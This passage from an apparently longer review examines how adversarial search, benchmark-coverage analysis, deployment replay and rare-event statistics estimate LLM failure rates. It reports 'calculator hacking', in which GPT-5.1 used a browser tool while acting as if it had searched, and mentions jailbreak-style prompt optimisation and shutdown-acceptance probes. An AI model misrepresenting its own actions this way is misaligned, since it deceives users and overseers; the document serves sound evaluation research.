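For Llama-3.1-8B, ProbeLLM and the benchmarks found almost the same number of failures, but ProbeLLM's fell into 19 groups and the benchmarks' into 4. ProbeLLM's higher group count therefore isn't just a result of finding more failures.

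Many failures fit no group. Huang and colleagues report this share for five target models, and it ranged from 31.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 50.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of these failures may be new kinds of error that the search found only once, and others may be random mistakes by the model or errors in the answer key. ProbeLLM runs the target once on each question, so it can't distinguish random mistakes from repeatable errors.

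Five people with training in computer science checked samples of the output. They judged 93.6% of the questions answerable, 96.4% unambiguous and 93.6% of the answer keys correct. They agreed with the automatic judge every time.

Those are good figures for generated questions, but a search for questions that a model fails also favors questions with wrong answer keys. DeepSeek-v3.2 failed 42% of the questions. If 6.4% of all keys are wrong and it fails every question that has one, wrong keys account for about 15% of its failures. Under the same assumptions, the share would be about 22% for GPT-5.2, which failed 29% when it was the target.

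The answer keys may be less accurate with other generators. GPT-5.2 failed 32% of the questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, but 46% of those from Llama-3.3-70B, a much weaker model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 31% and 56%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the method works with any generator and improves with stronger ones. But the higher failure rates on Llama's questions look more like a sign of wrong keys, since a weak model is more likely to write wrong keys than valid questions that defeat a stronger model. Python and web search could make up for some of Llama's weakness, so only a check of its keys would settle the question.

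### New errors or new topics

To test whether ProbeLLM had found new kinds of failure, Huang and colleagues mixed equal numbers of failures from ProbeLLM and from the benchmarks, then sorted the mixture into groups. Only a small fraction of the groups contained failures from both sources, and many contained only ProbeLLM's. They conclude that ProbeLLM uncovered many failure modes that the benchmarks had not.

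The test can't establish that hard prompts find failures the benchmark misses, because the embeddings encode the question as well as the error. A broad search deliberately varies the topic, so its failures will tend to have embeddings far from the benchmark's even when the cause is the same. The festival and lamp examples would probably fall into different groups here too. GPT-5.2's style of writing questions could separate the two sources further.

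A human test of the groups has the same weakness. The five annotators saw four failures from one group and one from another, and picked out the odd one 93% of the time. But if four failures concern databases and the fifth concerns chemistry, an annotator can pick out the fifth by its topic without knowing why the model failed.

The number of groups also depends on the settings of the grouping program. Huang and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings on four targets. They found that pairs of failures that shared a group under at least one combination did so under 55% to 82% of the combinations on average, depending on the target. They call this highly consistent, but at 55%, the average pair is separated under almost half of the combinations, so the gap between 4 groups and 10 is less exact than it looks.

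Two groups appear in the paper with descriptions and examples. In one, a model designing a library database stores the author's name in the table of books, although it has also made a separate table of authors. Anyone who corrects a name then has to do so in two places. This is a specific and useful finding, and it could well be an error that the five benchmarks have no way to show. (The question has many acceptable answers, however, which sits oddly with the paper's restriction to questions with definite ones.)

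In the other group, the model makes a small error in a chain of operations on 32-bit numbers, and the error carries through every later step. The topic may be new, but the cause looks like the build-up of small errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe. Huang and colleagues describe the example question instead of printing it, so readers can't check the answer key.

Some evidence suggests that hard prompts find failures with different causes from those that benchmarks find. When Huang and colleagues trained two models on failures from ProbeLLM, the models improved on other failures that ProbeLLM had found, but their scores on unused benchmark questions stayed about the same. If both kinds of failure had the same causes, the training should have raised both scores. This is only weak evidence, because gains stopped growing at 150 to 200 training examples, and a set that small may be too narrow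 to affect a broad benchmark.

### No random control

Huang and colleagues compared ProbeLLM with two other adaptive methods on Llama-3.1-8B, but did not run a control with random generation. AutoDetect turns a model's low-scoring answers into topics and writes harder questions about them, and PAIR comes from research on getting round safeguards. When the methods started from MMLU, Llama got 86% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, compared with 67% of AutoDetect's and 46% of PAIR's. The differences were similar or larger on the other benchmarks.

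Those comparisons don't isolate the effect of the search. ProbeLLM starts with questions the target has already failed, while the other two methods start with ordinary benchmark questions. ProbeLLM's generator can also use Python and web search, and Huang and colleagues credit these tools for its better questions. They describe the comparison as a reference point rather than a strict contest, especially for PAIR, which has a different goal.

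The search itself may help find failures, since questions deeper in the tree had higher error rates on four of the five benchmarks. But deeper questions may also be longer or more technical, and a generator could write such questions without any search. Questions built with tools also exposed more failures than simple rewordings did, which suggests the tools help.

The paper offers a proof that local search identifies a failure mode, but it counts a mode as confirmed once the search finds a second failure near the first, which is a low standard. If a model fails 30% of nearby questions for unrelated reasons, testing ten variants will find at least one more failure 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

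A proper control would have GPT-5.2 write 500 questions with the same tools and starting topics, without telling it which ones the target failed. The same program would then group the target's failures on these questions. Since a ProbeLLM question costs less than ten cents, the control would cost less than $50 per target. ProbeLLM shows that a language model with tools can write many non-benchmark questions that other models get wrong, but without this control it doesn't show that tree search finds more kinds of error than plain generation would. HARDEN has the same gap.

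### Finding what benchmarks leave out

Researchers can also look for missed failures by examining the benchmark instead of attacking the model. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, using a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They treat each feature as a concept, with a label such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions".

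For every benchmark question, they measured how strongly each concept was active, averaged over the words. The coverage of a concept is then

its total activity across the benchmark / the average total for all concepts.

A value of 1 means average coverage. If a concept has a total of 2 and the average concept has 8, its coverage is 0.25. The researchers averaged coverage over ten benchmarks, including GSM8K and tests of reasoning, factual accuracy and social bias.

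Of the concepts in Llama 3.1 8B's features, 314 (about 1%) were missing from the whole benchmark suite. They included regulatory compliance and the assistant explaining why it needs more information. Football, especially the English Premier League, was among the best-covered subjects. The method also found little about compilers or computer security in the programming benchmark SWE-bench. People can confirm this gap, because none of the benchmark's twelve source projects is a compiler or a security tool.

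Most of the concepts missing from a particular benchmark are irrelevant to it. A mathematics test, for example, doesn't need to cover the Premier League. Nine of the ten benchmarks lacked at least 30% of all concepts, but a language model judged only 5% to 35% of Llama's concepts relevant to any given benchmark.

A coverage gap also doesn't show that the model fails, since the model may do well on the concepts the benchmark leaves out. Bohacek and colleagues suggest, as future work, writing questions for the missing concepts and running the model on them. Combined with a random control, this could test the claim better than ProbeLLM does, because the evaluator would know before writing a question that the benchmark doesn't cover its subject.

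The same method can rank a model's weaknesses on concepts that the benchmarks do cover. For each concept, it averages the model's scores on the questions, weighted by how active the concept is in each. If a concept has an activity of 0.8 in a question the model gets wrong and 0.2 in one it gets right, the concept's score is 0.2.

The concepts on which Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest included politely refusing requests, telling the time and spelling palindromes. Some of these are known weaknesses of language models, which gives the method some credibility. But Bohacek and colleagues point out that a concept can also score badly because it happens to be active in hard questions. One low-scoring concept was contrast adjustment in photographs, although the model can't process images. The concept turned out to be active in text about image editing.

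The scores were stable when the researchers dropped a random fifth of the questions, with standard deviations of 0.014 for performance and 0.025 for coverage. Features from a different model gave similar themes but a different list of concepts. The method can't find gaps in anything the model has no feature for, and those gaps may include some of the model's worst weaknesses.

### Checks against real use

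None of these results shows that a failure matters outside the test. The most convincing evidence would be a failure that a search found before a model's release and that users encountered afterwards. Huang and colleagues did not compare the failures they found with real use, and neither did Kumaran and colleagues for HARDEN.

The best evidence is of real conversations revealing failures that deliberate tests had missed, rather than the reverse. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last response and had a newer model write a replacement. Automatic graders then checked for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looked for new ones. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 models from August 2025 to March 2026.

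The clearest find was "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI was not tracking this behaviour when it released the model. Williams and colleagues found that the audit would have revealed it if OpenAI had run the audit before release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour that they already knew existed.

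Calculator hacking is a valid error of a new kind that existing tests had missed, but a large sample of ordinary conversations, not selected for difficulty, was enough to reveal it. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports the same result with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at about the same rate as in real use, even though those prompts were written to much older models.

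Prompts selected for difficulty were worse than replayed conversations for predicting changes in known misbehaviour. OpenAI keeps a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues used it to predict whether banned content, such as sexual material, would become more or less common with each new model. In a small sample of 13 cases where the rate changed by at least half, the difficult prompts gave the right direction in 7, no better than chance, and the replayed conversations in 12.

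Replaying conversations also produced null results:

- The researchers had registered a prediction that replay would forecast GPT-5.4's misbehaviour better than assuming no change from the previous model. The data did not support it (*p* = 0.66).
- Their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, so that release offered no second chance to test whether replay finds one.
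- For GPT-5.4, replay predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the error seems to come from differences between the test system and the real one.
- On WildChat, the errors were about 37 times as large for misbehaviour related to tools and long tasks as for the other kinds. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools.

Users' reactions can also point to failures. OpenAI used models to find past conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and these conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec. The method presumably misses deceptions that users never notice.

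Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, whose scenarios are designed to elicit rare and serious misbehaviour. A judge model checked responses to 10,000 WildChat prompts for anything misaligned, and 11 of the models it rated also had published Petri scores. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This may be because responses in ordinary conversations give some evidence about serious misbehaviour. It may instead be because common faults, such as poor refusals or made-up facts, account for much of Petri's overall score, which Sheahan and Carroll consider the more cautious explanation. They don't know which is right. Either way, Petri's elaborate scenarios added little to the overall ranking, though they may still expose particular failures that WildChat doesn't.

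### Where the claim holds

The evidence that hard prompts find failures benchmarks miss is strongest for narrow errors on questions with checkable answers, and small edits provide better evidence than ProbeLLM does. GSM8K has few if any questions with a tempting but irrelevant number like the five small kiwis, so it could hardly show how often such numbers mislead a model. A benchmark that asks each question in only one wording also can't show sensitivity to wording, which Liang and colleagues found by searching for bad paraphrases. But in each study the researchers had chosen the type of error in advance, and the kiwi example came from a hunch rather than a search.

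Large samples of real conversations currently have a better record than hard prompts at finding misbehaviour in ordinary chats, but they are likely to miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

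Below that limit, evaluators have to write or search for prompts that make the failure more likely. On safety, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues found in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) that automatically optimised prompts produced many more measured failures than static prompts. Failures this rare are the hardest to check against real use, because the conversations that would confirm them may not have happened yet.

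## Estimating failure rates from a search

The share of questions that a model fails in a search like ProbeLLM's doesn't show how often it fails in use. The failure rate in use is an average over the prompts that users send:

failure rate in use = Σ *P*(*x*) *f*(*x*),

where *P*(*x*) is the share of traffic that consists of prompt *x*, and *f*(*x*) is the chance that the model's response to it fails (1 minus the pass rate). The share of failures in a search is also an average of *f*(*x*), but it counts each prompt as often as the search chose it.

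Suppose a search finds that a model fails 40% of questions like the festival and lamp examples, where both ends count. If such questions make up 0.1% of traffic, they add 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004, or 0.04 percentage points, to the overall failure rate. That is 400 failures in a million prompts. If the model fails 1% of all other prompts, those prompts produce 9,990 failures, and the overall rate is about 1.04%. The 400 failures may still deserve more attention than the 9,990 if they do more harm.

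### What a random test can miss

A random sample of users' prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but it rarely catches rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 prompts, the chance that it appears in a 1,000-prompt test is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01.

If a model fails on one prompt in 100,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 99% chance of missing the failure. A service that handles ten million prompts a day would still produce about 100 of these failures daily. A test needs about 300,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

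If a model has no failures on 1,000 random prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%, or one failure in 334 prompts. This bound is the rate *p* at which a test of that size would still find no failures 5% of the time, so it solves (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05. For *n* prompts, the bound is approximately 3/*n*. It assumes that the prompts are a random sample of traffic and that the grader misses no failures. A search that finds no failures in 1,000 prompts gives no such bound, because its prompts are not a random sample.

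A random test could miss the failures even in the region with the 40% failure rate. A random sample of 1,000 prompts contains, on average, one prompt from that region, and has only a 33% chance of including a failure from it.

### Weighting a search by traffic

*Importance weighting* corrects for a search's choice of prompts. If the search draws prompt *x* with probability *Q*(*x*), its result gets the weight *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*). The estimate is the average of weight × result, where a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0. It is right on average because *Q*(*x*) cancels:

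Σ *Q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*) = Σ *P*(*x*) *f*(*x*).

Suppose a search sends half of its 1,000 prompts to the both-ends region and draws the rest at random from other traffic.

| | Share of traffic | Share of search | Weight | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both ends count | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 200 of 500 |
| Everything else | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 5 of 500 |

The raw share of failures is 20.5%. The weighted estimate is (200 × 0.002 + 5 × 1.998) / 1,000, or 1.04%, which is correct.

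But one failure elsewhere counts as much as 999 in the region, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the five failures outside it. Its standard error is about 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.32 for a plain random sample of 1,000 prompts, so the search has made the estimate less precise. To estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible, the evaluator should draw only about five of the 1,000 prompts from the region.

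Weighting gives a more precise estimate than random sampling when the search concentrates on the prompts that cause most of the failures in use. If the model never failed outside the region, the estimate from the same search would have a standard error about 29 times smaller than one from random sampling. But the evaluator couldn't be sure that the model never fails there, since 500 passes outside the region are compatible with a failure rate of 0.6%.

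### When the weights break down

Suppose that 1% of traffic mixes two languages and that the model fails on 10% of those prompts. These failures add 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate, more than the both-ends questions do. If the search never generates such a prompt, reweighting the results cannot account for these failures. The estimate will then be too low, and the error can't be detected from the results.

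Prompts that the search rarely writes cause a different problem. If the search writes a mixed-language prompt once in 10,000 tries, each such prompt gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.0001 = 100. A search of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of recording a failure of this kind. If it records none, the estimate leaves these failures out. If it does record one, the estimated failure rate usually rises by ten percentage points. The estimate is correct on average over many searches, but hardly any single search comes close to the true rate.

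Yang, Mittal and colleagues call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). They check for it with the *effective sample size*, commonly calculated as (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², where *w* is the weight of each result. For the search in the table it is 501, so the 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 501 equally weighted ones. A few very large weights would reduce it sharply. But the formula uses only the prompts that the search drew, so the effective sample size can be high even when the search has missed a whole region.

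Mixing ordinary prompts into the search helps with both problems. If a tenth of the prompts come at random from real traffic, every kind of prompt has some chance of appearing and no weight can exceed 10.

To calculate the weights, the evaluator also needs to know *P*(*x*), the probability that a user will type a given question, and *Q*(*x*), the probability that the search will write it. Nobody has a formula for the first, and the second is hard to calculate for an adaptive search. An evaluator can instead group questions into regions and estimate each region's share of traffic by classifying a random sample of conversations. If the both-ends region could make up anywhere from 0.01% to 1% of traffic, a 40% failure rate there adds between 0.004 and 0.4 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

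The 40% needs checking too, on a fresh random sample of users' prompts from the region, because the search may have kept the wordings that the model failed on.

### ProEval

An evaluator can predict the target's results on untested questions instead of weighting the results it already has. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind project unrelated to ProbeLLM, uses a *surrogate model* to predict the target's score on every question in a benchmark. The surrogate learns from other models' results on the same questions.

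Suppose ten other models have answered the festival and lamps questions. Five failed the festival, four of those five also failed the lamps, and nobody else did. Before the target answers anything, its predicted chance of failing the lamps is 0.4. If it fails the festival, the prediction rises to 0.8, and if it passes, the prediction falls to 0. ProEval's surrogate, a *Gaussian process*, makes such adjustments for all the questions at once and also tracks how uncertain each prediction is. (It allows for noise in the scores, so its predictions would move a little less.)

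The estimated failure rate is the average prediction over the whole benchmark, so running a hard question doesn't inflate the estimate as long as the surrogate is accurate.

ProEval has separate rules for choosing the next question:

- *To estimate the average*, it runs the question that would most reduce the uncertainty in the average. This rule doesn't depend on the target's earlier answers, so the evaluator can choose a whole batch in advance.
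- *To find failures*, it considers only questions that the target is likely to fail, and runs the one with the most uncertain prediction.

The table shows how many percentage points the estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash were from its true failure rate after it had answered 1% of each benchmark. StrategyQA has yes/no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that require unstated reasoning steps. In DICES, the model judges whether conversations are safe.

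| Benchmark | Random sampling | Surrogate, random questions | Surrogate, chosen questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StrategyQA | 6.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| GSM8K | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| MMLU, law questions | 6.3 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| DICES | 10.0 | 6.4 | 6.7 |

On StrategyQA, most of the gain comes from the surrogate, while on the law questions most of it comes from choosing the questions.

Huang and colleagues report that, for Gemini 2.5 Flash on four benchmarks, ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples than other methods to come within one percentage point of the true rate. The surrogate often needed only one or two answers, so the estimate must come mainly from the other models' results. The reported counts also include only the samples needed to reach that one-point error, and an evaluator who doesn't know the true rate can't tell when to stop.

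The savings depend on other models having answered the same questions and on the target's pattern of failures resembling theirs. Using unsuitable source models raised the error by up to 100 times. ProEval therefore groups models by their results on other benchmarks, learns only from the target's group, and gives no estimate if that group has fewer than three models. In one such grouping, 3 of the 16 models studied were outliers.

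When no model has answered the questions, ProEval has to estimate their similarity from the text alone. In this setting it beat random sampling on six of nine benchmarks, but on StrategyQA its error was 13.4 points, more than twice that of random sampling. It would also have to rely on the text alone for new prompts from a search.

Even an accurate estimate is an average over a benchmark. To measure the failure rate in use, the evaluator would have to replace the benchmark with a random sample of real prompts.

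### ProEval's generated questions

To find failures outside the benchmark, ProEval has a language model write new questions. ProEval picks a topic, favouring those that have produced failures but also trying neglected ones. Separately, it uses the surrogate to pick existing questions that the target will probably fail. The language model then writes questions on the chosen topic that are difficult in the same way, much as an evaluator might turn the festival question into one about street lamps.

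Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions for the results below. "Unguided" means that it received neither a topic nor examples of likely failures.

| Target | Question style | Failed, guided by topic | Failed, unguided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | StrategyQA | 18.9% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 | GSM8K | 16.8% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | StrategyQA | 33.0% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GSM8K | 20.7% | 7.3% |

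On StrategyQA-type questions, guidance raised the discovery rate nearly fourfold for GPT-5 but made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and chance could easily explain the gap for Gemini. Gemini's unguided rate of 30.3% is odd, because the weaker Gemma 3 failed only 20.5% of unguided questions.

Unlike ProbeLLM's comparison, this one gives random generation the same generator and the same number of questions. Another control shows that the surrogate's choice of examples matters. In a version without topics, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 21% to 28% of the maths questions when the surrogate chose the examples, and 6% when the program chose them at random. But the budget doesn't include collecting the other models' results, which only the surrogate needs.

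Gemini 3 Pro generated both the questions and the answer keys. When four of the researchers solved 80 of the questions, they found that eight of the keys (10%) were wrong. In five of those cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer, so the grader missed a failure. Huang and colleagues conclude that the true failure rates are higher than the reported ones. That seems right for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a stronger target would answer more of the miskeyed questions correctly and be marked wrong. The sample also mixed guided and unguided questions, so it doesn't show whether guidance produced more wrong keys. If it did, part of GPT-5's 18.9% could be due to wrong keys.

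The 18.9% and the 5.1% are both averages over questions that Gemini 3 Pro wrote. Nobody knows how often users ask similar questions, so neither figure is GPT-5's failure rate in use.

### Very rare outputs

An error of one percentage point is acceptable for a benchmark, but it is too large to detect a failure that occurs once in 100,000 prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied such failures in an artificial setting where the probability of every prompt was known. They fed random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, to tiny language models with one to four layers. For each of many tokens, they asked how often the model would rank it as the most likely next token.

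Wu and Hilton computed reference answers from about 4.3 billion runs for each model and type of text. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, then gave each estimation method a computing budget equal to 65,536 runs. With so few runs, random sampling would nearly always return an estimate of zero.

Two of the methods searched for text that produced the chosen token and applied importance weights. Another method collected the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) from ordinary runs, split each set into two parts, and recombined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes that the two parts are independent. Importance weighting gave the best estimates, and recombination also beat random sampling.

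Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods that don't search for inputs. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

Many of the estimates were zero, which Wu and Hilton's scoring formula couldn't handle, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known answers. An evaluator estimating the rate of a real rare failure wouldn't have those answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a score that accepts zeros. For the rarest tokens, the importance-weighting methods often found no text that made the model output the token, so they returned zero.

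Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event in stages. If one in ten of the remaining cases passes each of nine successive thresholds, the final probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion, although passing any single threshold is not rare. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on two of the three models and roughly tied with recombination on the third. Recombination did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

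Other researchers hold the prompt fixed and estimate *f*(*x*), the chance of a bad response to it. With an open model, they can calculate the weights exactly because they can see the probability of each token the model writes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) altered copies of five open models to misbehave more often than the originals, then drew responses from the copies. The weighted estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Yang and colleagues trained altered copies of two small models and used them to estimate the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. For GPT-2 and events rarer than one in ten million, 128 responses after training were typically enough to estimate the probability to within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated runs.

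A precise estimate of one prompt's failure rate may be a poor guide to the rates for similar prompts. When Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful requests without trying to bypass the safeguards, the chance of a harmful response sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude.

### Forecasting from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a small test. They call *f*(*x*) the *elicitation probability* of a prompt. A prompt that has never produced a failure may still have an elicitation probability of 0.001, and the highest values in a small test help estimate the highest values among many more prompts.

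The forecast has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of prompts and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*, where *S*(*ψ*) is the share of prompts that score above *ψ*.
4. Extend the line to *S* = 1/*n* to forecast the highest score among *n* prompts, and convert it back to a probability.

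The line comes from *extreme value theory*, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the relationship becomes nearly straight once the scores are high enough. The theory doesn't guarantee that the ten highest scores in a particular test are high enough.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the trend is a straight line, each further tenfold increase in prompts reduces the exponent by a quarter of its current size.

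| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | Forecast |

A test that drew one response per prompt would probably have shown no failures. But the forecast is sensitive to the highest scores. If the top value in the test were 0.002 instead of 0.001, a line through the same two points would forecast 0.06 for 100,000 prompts, nearly three times the original forecast.

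Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure among *n* prompts,

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

The probability that at least one prompt elicits the behavior can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to do so. With 100,000 prompts that each have an elicitation probability of 0.00001, it is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 harmful requests on each of 19 subjects. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The targets were two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions.

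The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were also too low more often (72% of the time, compared with 34%), which matters because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

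To save computing time, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, although many other responses would also be harmful. In a smaller trial with sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, their forecasts of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5 were correct in 75% of cases. They also tried the method on multiple-choice questions, such as whether a model should accept changes that would temporarily shut it down. On these questions, the average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

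The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, because checking them against millions or billions of prompts would have cost too much. A forecast for a service with billions of prompts would extrapolate well past the range anyone has checked.

Angell and colleagues used their weighted estimates for all harmful responses in place of the fixed text, and report reliable forecasts for unseen requests. However, their 7,725 requests were 25 rewordings each of 309 originals, and they split them at random into 30% for the test and 70% for checking. Nearly every original must have had rewordings in both groups, so the unseen requests were not very new. The check also used only about twice as many requests as the test.

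All these forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real traffic. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that Jones and colleagues' forecast may be inaccurate when real traffic contains a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. It also reports that fine-tuning can make a model's worst failures easier to forecast, with little or no loss of safety or performance.

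Adding prompts from a search to the test wouldn't fix the forecast. If an evaluator added ten prompts with elicitation probabilities around 0.5 to the 1,000 random ones above, their scores would be the ten highest, and the line would describe the search instead of the traffic. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare to come up in use. If a search reveals a kind of prompt that the random test missed, the evaluator should sample that kind separately and estimate how often users send it.
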